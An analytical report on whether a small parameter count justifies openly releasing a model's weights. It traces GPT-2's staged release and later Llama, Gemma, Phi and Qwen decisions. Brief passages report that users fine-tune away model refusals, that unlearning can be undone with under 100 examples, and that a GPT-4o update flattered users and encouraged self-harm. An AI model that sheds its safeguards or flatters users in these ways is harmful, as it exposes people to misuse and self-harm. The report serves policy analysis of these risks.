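# The presumption that small AI models are safe to release openly

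## What it means to open a small model, and the argument from size

Language models are computer programs that generate text and code, and developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba build them in many sizes. Developers keep some models on their own servers, where customers reach them through a website or a paid connection. They publish others, called open-weight models, as files that anyone can download, run and modify. In 2019 OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, with time between releases to study the effects. Since then, developers have often published small models while keeping larger ones back. Size has also served as an argument about safety. This report uses "the presumption" to mean the belief that a model's small size is in itself good reason to expect low risk from publishing its weights.

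The presumption leans on a few technical facts, starting with what a published model file contains.

### Parameters, families and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In training, the network guesses the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right guess more likely. The weights and some other learned numbers are the model's parameters, though in practice people use the two words interchangeably. The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, and "8B" in a model's name means about eight billion parameters.

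The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. A recent model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and becomes a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller set of examples, turning it into an assistant or a coding tool. Developers also use this stage to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring for abuse, operate outside the model.

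Developers tend to release models in families of several sizes that share a name and often have related training. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) came in four sizes, with roughly 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters. A developer's most capable model at a given time is called its flagship.

### How much memory a model needs

A small model is one that runs on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. Whether it fits is mostly a matter of multiplication:

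memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The smallest Llama 3.2 model has 1.23 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the model needs about 2.5 gigabytes. The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* reports tests on an ordinary Android phone, where the file took up 2,358 megabytes. The running program used 3,185 megabytes of memory, because it needs working space in addition to the parameters.

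Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Meta cut most of this model's layers to 4 bits and kept a few at 8. This reduced the file to 1,083 megabytes and raised the phone's output from 19 tokens a second to 50. The model's score on MMLU, a test of exam questions across many subjects, fell only slightly, from 49.3 to 47.3, but its score on a test of using software tools fell from 25.7 to 15.9.

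At the other end of the range, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. The model needs 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter and 810 at two. Even at one byte, it takes at least eight data-center processors at about $25,000 each, not including the server.

### How much computing went into it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, which researchers measure in FLOP (floating point operations). The standard estimate is also short:

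training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. Each parameter requires roughly two operations per token to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. Meta trained the 1.23-billion-parameter Llama on up to 9 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

The formula depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of the parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ operations. The smaller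 model therefore took more compute to train, which matters for any law that sets a threshold in training compute.

Even so, the estimate can leave out much of what went into a small model, because many small models start from larger ones. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Meta made its 1B and 3B models by first pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network and adjusting what remained. It then trained the pruned models with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. For each token of text, the teachers supplied a score for every possible next token, and those scores became the student's targets. A full set of scores carries more information than the one token that came next, and Meta says it used this method because a student can do better this way than it would from scratch. The estimate for the 1B model leaves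 out the compute used to train its 8B parent, which is about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula, some eleven times the 1B model's own figure.

Distillation cannot produce a model better than the best existing one, since it needs a teacher model to learn from, but it can spread ability quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models.

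### Why a release is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face could remove the file, which would stop many casual users, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.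 A fix to a closed model also reaches every user at once, whereas the developer of an open one can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Requests to a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, where staff can log them, filter them and block accounts. With a downloaded model, requests can stay on the user's machine, which gives the user more privacy but also means that no one is monitoring how the model is used.

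Safeguards fare little better. Users can choose not to run an external filter. They can also fine-tune away the model's own refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite findings that this happened with common, harmless datasets.

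All of this applies to a model with one billion parameters as much as to one with 400 billion. So the developer has only one chance to judge the risk, before release. Open weights bring large benefits, including cheaper research and versions for languages that big companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. But it is hard to know whether a given model falls into this group. Reasoning from size is attractive largely because proper testing takes experts, time and money, while the parameter count is known before training starts and costs nothing to look up.

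### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Smaller models are less capable than larger ones.
2. Less capable models do less harm.
3. A size that is harmless now will stay harmless.
4. A finding about a large model covers the smaller ones.
5. Size affects risk only through capability.

If all five hold, a low parameter count is good reason to expect low risk. If any one fails, a particular model may still be low-risk, but showing that requires evidence other than its size.

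This is a reconstruction, and some developers have endorsed more of it than others. Meta asserts two of the premises in the Llama 3.2 card, which describes the 1B and 3B models as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1 and applies to them the results of weapons-related tests on the 70B and 405B models. Other developers have merely published a small model and kept a large one private. That fits the presumption, but it fits commercial motives equally well, since a company may give away a model it can't easily sell and charge for one it can.

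### The case for it

The best evidence for the presumption concerns the link between size and capability. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters increase, following a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants fitted to experiments. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by the same percentage. Models with lower error have generally been more capable, and for about a decade most progress in AI came from larger training runs.

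The pattern is easy to see within a single model family. Meta tested its two smallest Llama 3.2 models alongside Llama 3.1 8B, the model it had pruned them from. All three are fine-tuned versions, and Meta released them within about two months of each other.

| Test | 1.23B | 3.21B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 |
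| BFCL V2 (using software tools) | 25.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.2 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| TLDR9+ (summarizing) | 16.8 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Open-rewrite (rewriting text) | 41.6 | 40.1 | 40.9 |

The larger model scores clearly higher on knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest model is barely above chance on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25. These upper rows are somewhat reassuring about help with a biological weapon, which calls for expert knowledge and long chains of reasoning. In the last two rows, however, the 3B model summarizes better than the 8B, and the smallest of the three has the top score for rewriting. These results give little reason to think that a smaller model is safer where a harm needs only fluent, plausible prose.

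*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for stricter conditions on open release but still treats size as relevant. It found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. It calls size "no longer a perfect measure" of capability or risk but still a proxy, because substantially larger models are often more capable. That seems right when comparing models of about the same date with similar training.

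### Where the premises could fail

The argument from size depends heavily on those two provisos. The power law for size assumes unlimited training data, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a parallel law for data. Its exponent of 0.095 implies that, for a sufficiently large model, ten times the data cuts the error by about a fifth. A small model can therefore make up for some of its disadvantage in size by training on far more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from better fine-tuning and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from size alone. If developers keep raising capability density, the measured ability a model has for its number of parameters, then a judgment that one billion parameters is harmless applies only to the training methods of a particular year.

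Publication makes this worse, because the weights remain available while methods improve. Someone can fine-tune a model that was weak when released on the outputs of a much stronger teacher model two years later. How much that would raise the risk is an empirical question, and the answer also depends on whether one counts total harm or only marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

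A test result for a large model applies to a smaller one only if the smaller model is no more capable at the particular dangerous task and, where the result depended on safeguards, its safeguards hold up as well as the large model's. A ranking by average score is not enough to establish this. A finding that the large model lacks a dangerous skill is therefore safer to extend to smaller models in its family than a finding that it refuses to use one.

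The premise that size matters only through capability is the least discussed and looks the weakest. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of their misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The 1.23-billion-parameter Llama runs on a phone, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, defines its scope by how close a model's capabilities in risky domains come to the frontier, not by parameter count.

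The sections that follow test these premises against the record, beginning with GPT-2.

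## GPT-2: releasing a model in order of size

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. The model continued any text a user gave it by predicting one word after another, and the largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters. The post included samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, but OpenAI admitted that a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also worried that people would use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake or abusive social media posts.

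So OpenAI published only the smallest version and held back the other three, along with the training data and code. Over the next nine months it released the larger versions in order of size.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
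| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.

### Why size set the order

OpenAI staff and outside partners wrote the updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It argues for releasing the models in order of size because larger versions tended to perform better, including at producing coherent text reliably, and so looked easier to misuse. Releasing them one at a time would leave time to analyze the risks and to apply lessons from the smaller versions to decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI also hoped that other researchers would use the time to work on countermeasures, and that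 the public would learn to be more suspicious of what it read.

In February, OpenAI had set no schedule and had not promised to publish the rest, although the report describes one continuous process. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in its May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance.

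The February post contains no separate risk assessment of the 124-million-parameter model. OpenAI calls it "much smaller" and gives no other reason for treating it differently. This is an early example of the presumption, and evidence against it appeared within months. Solaiman and colleagues cite a team led by David Adelani that fine-tuned this smallest version to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews, which human readers found convincing. The best detection software the team tried was 97% accurate. But the smallest GPT-2 was good enough for one kind of deception, which OpenAI had itself demonstrated in February by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

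OpenAI gathered more evidence for the larger versions, much of it from partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners signed a contract to receive a model, and some used a secure connection to generate text from it. The standard contract required a progress report every four weeks and gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript before the partner submitted it. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. These terms make sense for a model its developer considers dangerous, but they also give the developer power over the people who assess its risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results.

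### Did larger versions fool more people?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the surveys most relevant to model size. In their first experiments, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the most readable results. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. In August, OpenAI cited a related result in which 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found real ones credible. It wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, and released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

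In October, Kreps and McCain reported a follow-up survey, done without the human selection to resemble automated disinformation more closely. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. The researchers recruited 200 people per version through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

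The average scores were 6.07 for 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion. The 0.65-point gap between the two smaller versions was statistically significant, but the 0.19-point gap between the two larger ones was not. Kreps and McCain expected the smaller gap to become significant with more respondents, so the survey shows only that the difference was small, not that it was zero. The largest version also received full marks on all three scales from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. The averages understate this advantage for a propagandist who generates many stories and publishes only the best.

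The readers' comments help explain why size made so little difference. Several people noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Accuracy varied more between versions than believability did, but believability influenced people's judgments more. A larger model's extra knowledge helps a deceiver less when readers forgive mistakes. Some readers suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

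The survey has clear limits. Every story began from the same sentence about one event, and the respondents were more female, more Democratic and better educated than the US population. The survey also left out the 124-million-parameter version, so it doesn't show how credible people would have found text from the model OpenAI released on the first day.

### Extremist propaganda and the trouble with detectors

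Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what a hostile group could do by fine-tuning GPT-2. They fine-tuned a separate copy on writings and speeches from each of four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They then generated about 50 passages per copy from a common opening phrase and measured whether the vocabulary and topics matched the source material. The vocabulary and topics mostly matched, and the passages fell into distinct ideological clusters. There were lapses, such as a passage in which the copy trained on white supremacist texts attacked Christianity on behalf of the "radical left" before returning to its usual themes.

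The researchers tested the text for resemblance and had not yet asked anyone whether it was persuasive. They also did not compare versions of different sizes, so the result could not show whether the version with 1.5 billion parameters was any more capable than a smaller one. It did show that testing the model as published reveals little about what it can do after fine-tuning. GROVER, a system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had built to generate and detect fake news, lost much of its accuracy on text from the fine-tuned model.

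Model size mattered more in OpenAI's own detection experiments. Its simplest detector compared the frequencies of words and word pairs. On an even mix of real and generated text, where guessing would score 50%, it identified the smallest version's output with 88% accuracy and the largest version's with 74%. When OpenAI restricted the models to their 40 most likely next words at each step, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. OpenAI also built a stronger detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a separate language model, which reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version.

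A detector with 95% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when synthetic text is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time on both synthetic and genuine posts. It will catch 95 of the synthetic posts and wrongly flag 495 of the genuine ones, about five false alarms for every hit. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more, and in November it accepted that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone.

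OpenAI nevertheless gave detection as a reason for publishing the largest version. It had found that detectors trained on text from a large version also worked on text from smaller ones, but detectors trained on text from smaller versions worked poorly on text from larger ones. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the large version's text, but OpenAI had already published that text in May without the weights. Publishing the weights also made it possible to study fine-tuned copies, including for anyone who wanted to evade detection.

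### No strong evidence of misuse

OpenAI also monitored public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sort possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, people with moderate programming ability who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Among the first two tiers, they found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or cases of misuse. They attributed this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May.

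This is moderately good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about the third tier, which they considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive. They could hardly observe that tier, though they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They also wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups. On the forums, they could see only what people had done with the versions then available, the largest of which had been public for less than three months when OpenAI released the full model.

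### From the size of a model to the size of a step

OpenAI's reasons shifted over the nine months. In February it published the small version and withheld the larger ones. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first but substantially less risky than the full model, and added that many others could already train something comparable. By November it was comparing the full model with the 774-million-parameter version, which anyone could download. OpenAI wrote that the full model's gain in credibility seemed low, which made it "more inclined" to release it.

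So in May OpenAI saw a wide gap in risk between the 355-million-parameter model and the full one, but in November it saw only a narrow gap between the 774-million-parameter model and the full one. The two judgments are consistent if most of the added risk came with the step from 355 to 774 million parameters, where the survey found its significant jump. OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter model in August, before Kreps and McCain reported that result.

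Comparing each version with the last one released also hides the total gain. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, but by November it was being compared with a larger one. A developer could release much more capable models this way without any single increase looking large. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this deliberately, and it had other reasons for going ahead, including the lack of observed misuse and a growing list of benefits, such as completing code, correcting grammar and writing poetry. Still, the argument for release had changed. A small difference between a new model and an existing one is no evidence that either is safe, though it may show that withholding the new one achieves little.

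### Other people's copies

Withholding a model works only while others cannot build the same thing. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit their number and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model, none of which had published a full-size version. Several chose to hold back, including Hugging Face, which did not release its large GPT-2 model, and the developers of GROVER, who at first kept their largest versions private.

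Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish a copy of the full model, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so replication was evidently harder than it looked, at least for one person working alone. In his *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to "rookie mistakes", including letting test data mix with the training data, which makes a model look better than it is.

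In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they and their colleagues had trained their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI was withholding and made its weights public. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's code and rebuilt the training data by following links from the discussion site Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their model got similar prediction scores to OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets. Google provided the computing, which was worth about $50,000. To break text into tokens, they used an encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models, so the partial release supplied a component for copying the withheld model.

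Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult and that they had shown it was not. Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this in November. They wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated groups could reproduce the rest. Others had by then released models larger than GPT-2. The restriction still stopped people who lacked the skill or money to train a copy, but only until a group that had trained one published it.

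Jack Clark worked at OpenAI during the release and co-wrote the report. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspects that fewer people would have built copies if OpenAI had simply published the model, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test that, though the Brown announcement is subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Clark also puts the cost of training GPT-2 at roughly $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a way to train the smallest version from scratch for the price in its title.

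### Publicity stunt or trial run

The February decision was unpopular. Clark recalls people complaining that it was strange marketing for a trinket, that it broke with academic norms and with the openness in OpenAI's name, and that it came from young people making claims about a world they did not understand. The suspicion of marketing had some basis. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration of a model that most researchers could not use. This doesn't establish OpenAI's motive, since a company that sincerely wanted a public debate would also have briefed reporters.

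The complaint about research is easier to check. Outside scientists had to negotiate a contract to examine the full model, and Solaiman and colleagues describe those negotiations as extensive. The Brown team tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators about details of their tests. The Gradient's open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued for publication. The machine-learning site fast.ai gave further arguments in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

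OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop and other older tools for faking media, arguing that fakery had never been so easy or people so reliant on social media for the truth. It held that the habit of considering misuse before publication mattered more than the danger of this particular model. OpenAI had made a similar case when it called the release an experiment in publication norms and pointed to biology and computer security, where researchers had long debated what to publish. The experiment had some success. Other laboratories tried similar releases, and Salesforce drew on an early version of shared publication guidelines when it decided to release its own model, CTRL. But leaks could undermine staged release, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) illustrates with the image generator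 Stable Diffusion. Its developer began with hosted access in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

People who worked on the release still disagree about it. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as outsized caution relative to the model's apparent power, and linked it to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research and the second author of the 2019 report, replied that this assumption had played no part. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for this. Clark, who takes a middle position, says that all the misuses on the February list happened, but mostly later and with much better models, and that OpenAI had run too few experiments to back up each prediction.

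GPT-2's release led to no disaster, which is reasonable evidence that 1.5-billion-parameter models were fairly harmless with the methods of 2019. This doesn't show that the far more capable models of that size that came later are also harmless.

### GPT-3 stays on OpenAI's servers

Instead of releasing GPT-3's weights in stages, as it had with GPT-2, OpenAI began offering the model in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive the reply. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy. The largest models were too expensive and difficult for most organizations to run, but an API would make them available to smaller businesses. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access,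 which it could not do once people had downloaded a model.

Only the last of these is about safety, and it depends on control rather than size. An API also has its own risk. Solaiman and colleagues had pointed out in November 2019 that an easy public interface for generating text could enable misuse by people without technical skill. OpenAI accepted that risk with GPT-3 so that it could monitor users and turn them away.

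GPT-3 also came in a range of sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI kept all of the weights private, even those of the smallest version, which was almost exactly the size of the GPT-2 version it had published on the first day.

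## Small models opened while flagships stayed closed: Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen

After GPT-3, several companies sold access to their best model while giving smaller ones away. Google opened its Gemma models and kept Gemini on its own servers. Microsoft opened Phi while selling access to the much larger models of its partner OpenAI. Alibaba opened Qwen models of many sizes but kept its top line, the Max series, closed until August 2026. Meta opened small Llama models but also published its largest ones.

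Developers could have commercial as well as safety motives for opening small models and closing large ones, so the reasons they gave at the time matter. Most of those reasons concern research, cost, adoption, use on phones and laptops, or safety tests. A developer is using size as a safety argument only when it says that a small model can do little, or adds little to what larger ones already do.

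| Release | Reasons the developer gave | Size as a safety reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 2023 (7B to 65B) | Research access, low cost | No |
| Phi-2, 2023 (2.7B) | Research access, low cost | No |
| Gemma 1 to 3, 2024–2025 (1B to 27B) | Research, adoption, safety tests, little added risk | Yes, by comparison with larger models |
| Llama 3.2, 2024 (1B and 3B) | Mobile use, tests of larger models | Yes |
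| Gemma 4, 2026 (2.3B to 31B) | Adoption, use on devices, safety tests | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 2026 (2.4 trillion) | None for publishing the weights | No |

### Small enough to study

When Meta introduced its first LLaMA models in February 2023, it presented their small size as a benefit to researchers. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few people could study large language models because few could afford to run them, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), predicted that the 13-billion-parameter version would "help democratize the access and study of LLMs" because it could run on a single graphics processor.

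Meta applied the same restrictions to all four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and did not suggest that the smaller ones were safer. The license allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, officials, civil society groups and industry laboratories could have the weights. It did this "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". If Meta had thought the 7-billion-parameter model harmless, it could have released that version to everyone and screened applicants only for the larger ones, much as OpenAI had with GPT-2.

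Screening failed within a week, when the weights leaked through the forum 4chan, according to Wikipedia's article on LLaMA. Meta had little revenue to lose from the leak because, as Fortune (2023) reported at the launch, it was not yet using LLaMA in its products.

Microsoft made a similar case for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model it released in December 2023. On the model card, the company says it wanted to give researchers a "non-restricted small model" for work on safety. Microsoft's *Phi-2* adds that the model's small size suits experiments with fine-tuning and research into how a network's internal parts produce its answers. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Research Debuts Phi-2, New Small Language Model*, Sébastien Bubeck, a research manager at Microsoft, said the company was finding ways to make models cheaper and easier to train and wanted to share what it learned.

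Microsoft had filtered Phi-2's training data partly for safety, but it had not trained the model on human feedback, a common way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. One could infer from the release that Microsoft thought a model this small was safe to publish in that state, but the reason it gave was the value of such a model to researchers. When Microsoft introduced the 3.8-billion-parameter phi-3-mini the following year, it emphasized that the model ran on a phone and rivaled GPT-3.5, which is hard to reconcile with the view that small models are safe because they are weak.

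### Meta holds back the smaller model

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and allowed commercial use. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release, even though the largest model it released was twice that size. The Llama 2 paper gives the reason in a footnote: Meta had not had enough time to red-team the model, which means having people try to provoke harmful behavior from it.

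This shows that Meta was unwilling, in this case, to treat its tests of the 70-billion-parameter model as evidence that a smaller model in the same family was safe. It doesn't show that the 34-billion-parameter model was more dangerous. Fourteen months later, however, Meta described the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models as less capable derivatives and relied on weapons-related tests of much larger models. That is the clearest case of Meta using a model's small size as a reason to consider it safe.

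Even then, Meta was releasing its large models too. In July 2024 it had published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model to that point. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an accompanying letter that publishing models did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them.

Llama 3.2 also had a restriction that matched model size by coincidence. Its license withheld the rights to the multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Only the 11B and 90B models accepted images, so people in the EU could use the two smallest models but not the two largest, even though the license did not mention parameters. Someone who saw only the list of available files might have mistaken this for caution about large models.

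### Google's "negligible effect"

Google cited model size in its safety arguments more consistently than the other developers. In February 2024 it openly released the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They shared technology with Gemini, which Google described in the Gemma launch post as its largest and most capable widely available model.

In the technical report *Gemma* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google acknowledges that it cannot prevent people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes and that the release is irreversible. It also admits that the harms of open models are not yet well defined and that no established framework exists for evaluating them. Yet it concludes that Gemma will have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", given the capabilities of larger systems already available.

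Unlike the presumption, this is an argument about marginal risk, namely that larger systems can already do whatever Gemma can. It could hold even if small models became dangerous, as long as larger ones were at least as dangerous and as easy to misuse. But it still relies on size as a guide to what a model can do. It was also ambiguous in 2024, because "accessible" systems might include closed ones, whose developers can filter requests and ban users.

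Google tightened the comparison in the next two reports. *Gemma 2* (2024) expects a negligible effect because of the number of "larger and more powerful open models". The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeats the argument but drops the words "and more", leaving "larger powerful open models".

That small change may mean nothing, but by then Google was advertising that Gemma could beat much larger models. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) reported that the 27-billion-parameter version had outscored Llama 3 405B, a model fifteen times its size, in preliminary tests of which answers people preferred. The two claims are compatible, because people can prefer a model's answers even if it is no better at designing a toxin. But a developer that promotes a model as better than much larger ones can't also use "larger" to mean "more capable".

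The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not repeat the argument in its safety section. This doesn't show that Google had stopped believing it. Google could still have made the argument, because the report's ranking lists several open models that are far larger than Gemma 4 31B and score higher, including the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.1. The report states that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, and that Google shares such models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks.

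Google chose Gemma's sizes to suit hardware from phones to workstations, according to its *Gemma 4* launch post, which gives no safety reason for them. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops in June 2026, filling a gap in the range. The largest Gemma has grown from 7 billion parameters in 2024 to 31 billion in 2026, so Google has not held to a fixed size that it considers safe. Google DeepMind was still building on Gemma 4 in December 2026, when it released a version that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

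### What Google's safety tests can support

Google cited safety tests for every generation of Gemma. Such tests may be a better reason than small size to release a model openly, but that depends on what they measured.

Google had human raters compare answers from the first-generation Gemma models with those of Mistral 7B, a rival open model. On about 400 prompts covering basic safety, Gemma 7B had a win rate of 58% and Gemma 2B 56.5%. On about 1,000 prompts that tested creative writing, coding and following instructions, their win rates were 51.7% and 41.6%. So the smaller Gemma was clearly less useful, but the raters did not find it any safer. These ratings do not measure what someone could fine-tune either model to do.

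When it released Gemma 3, Google described a policy of "tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities". Farabet and Warkentin write that tests of more capable models often inform Google's assessment of less capable ones. But Gemma 3 had improved enough in science and mathematics that Google separately tested whether it could help someone make harmful substances, even though the models were small enough to run on a single processor. The results indicated a low level of risk. Deciding what to test by ability is more defensible than deciding by size, since a model's abilities are what might cause harm.

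Google DeepMind tested all sizes of Gemma 4 without external safety filters and found minimal violations of its content policies, according to the model card. Those policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Testing without filters was the right choice for an open model, because users can run it without them. The results are good evidence of how the published models respond, but weaker evidence of how fine-tuned copies would. The technical report says that Google upheld its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but the report's safety section gives no results for weapons or cyberattacks.

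### Alibaba opens its largest model

Alibaba only sometimes followed the pattern of opening small models and keeping large ones closed, and its open models were often large. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes how the company kept its trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max closed but opened Qwen3-VL, an image-reading model with 235 billion parameters.

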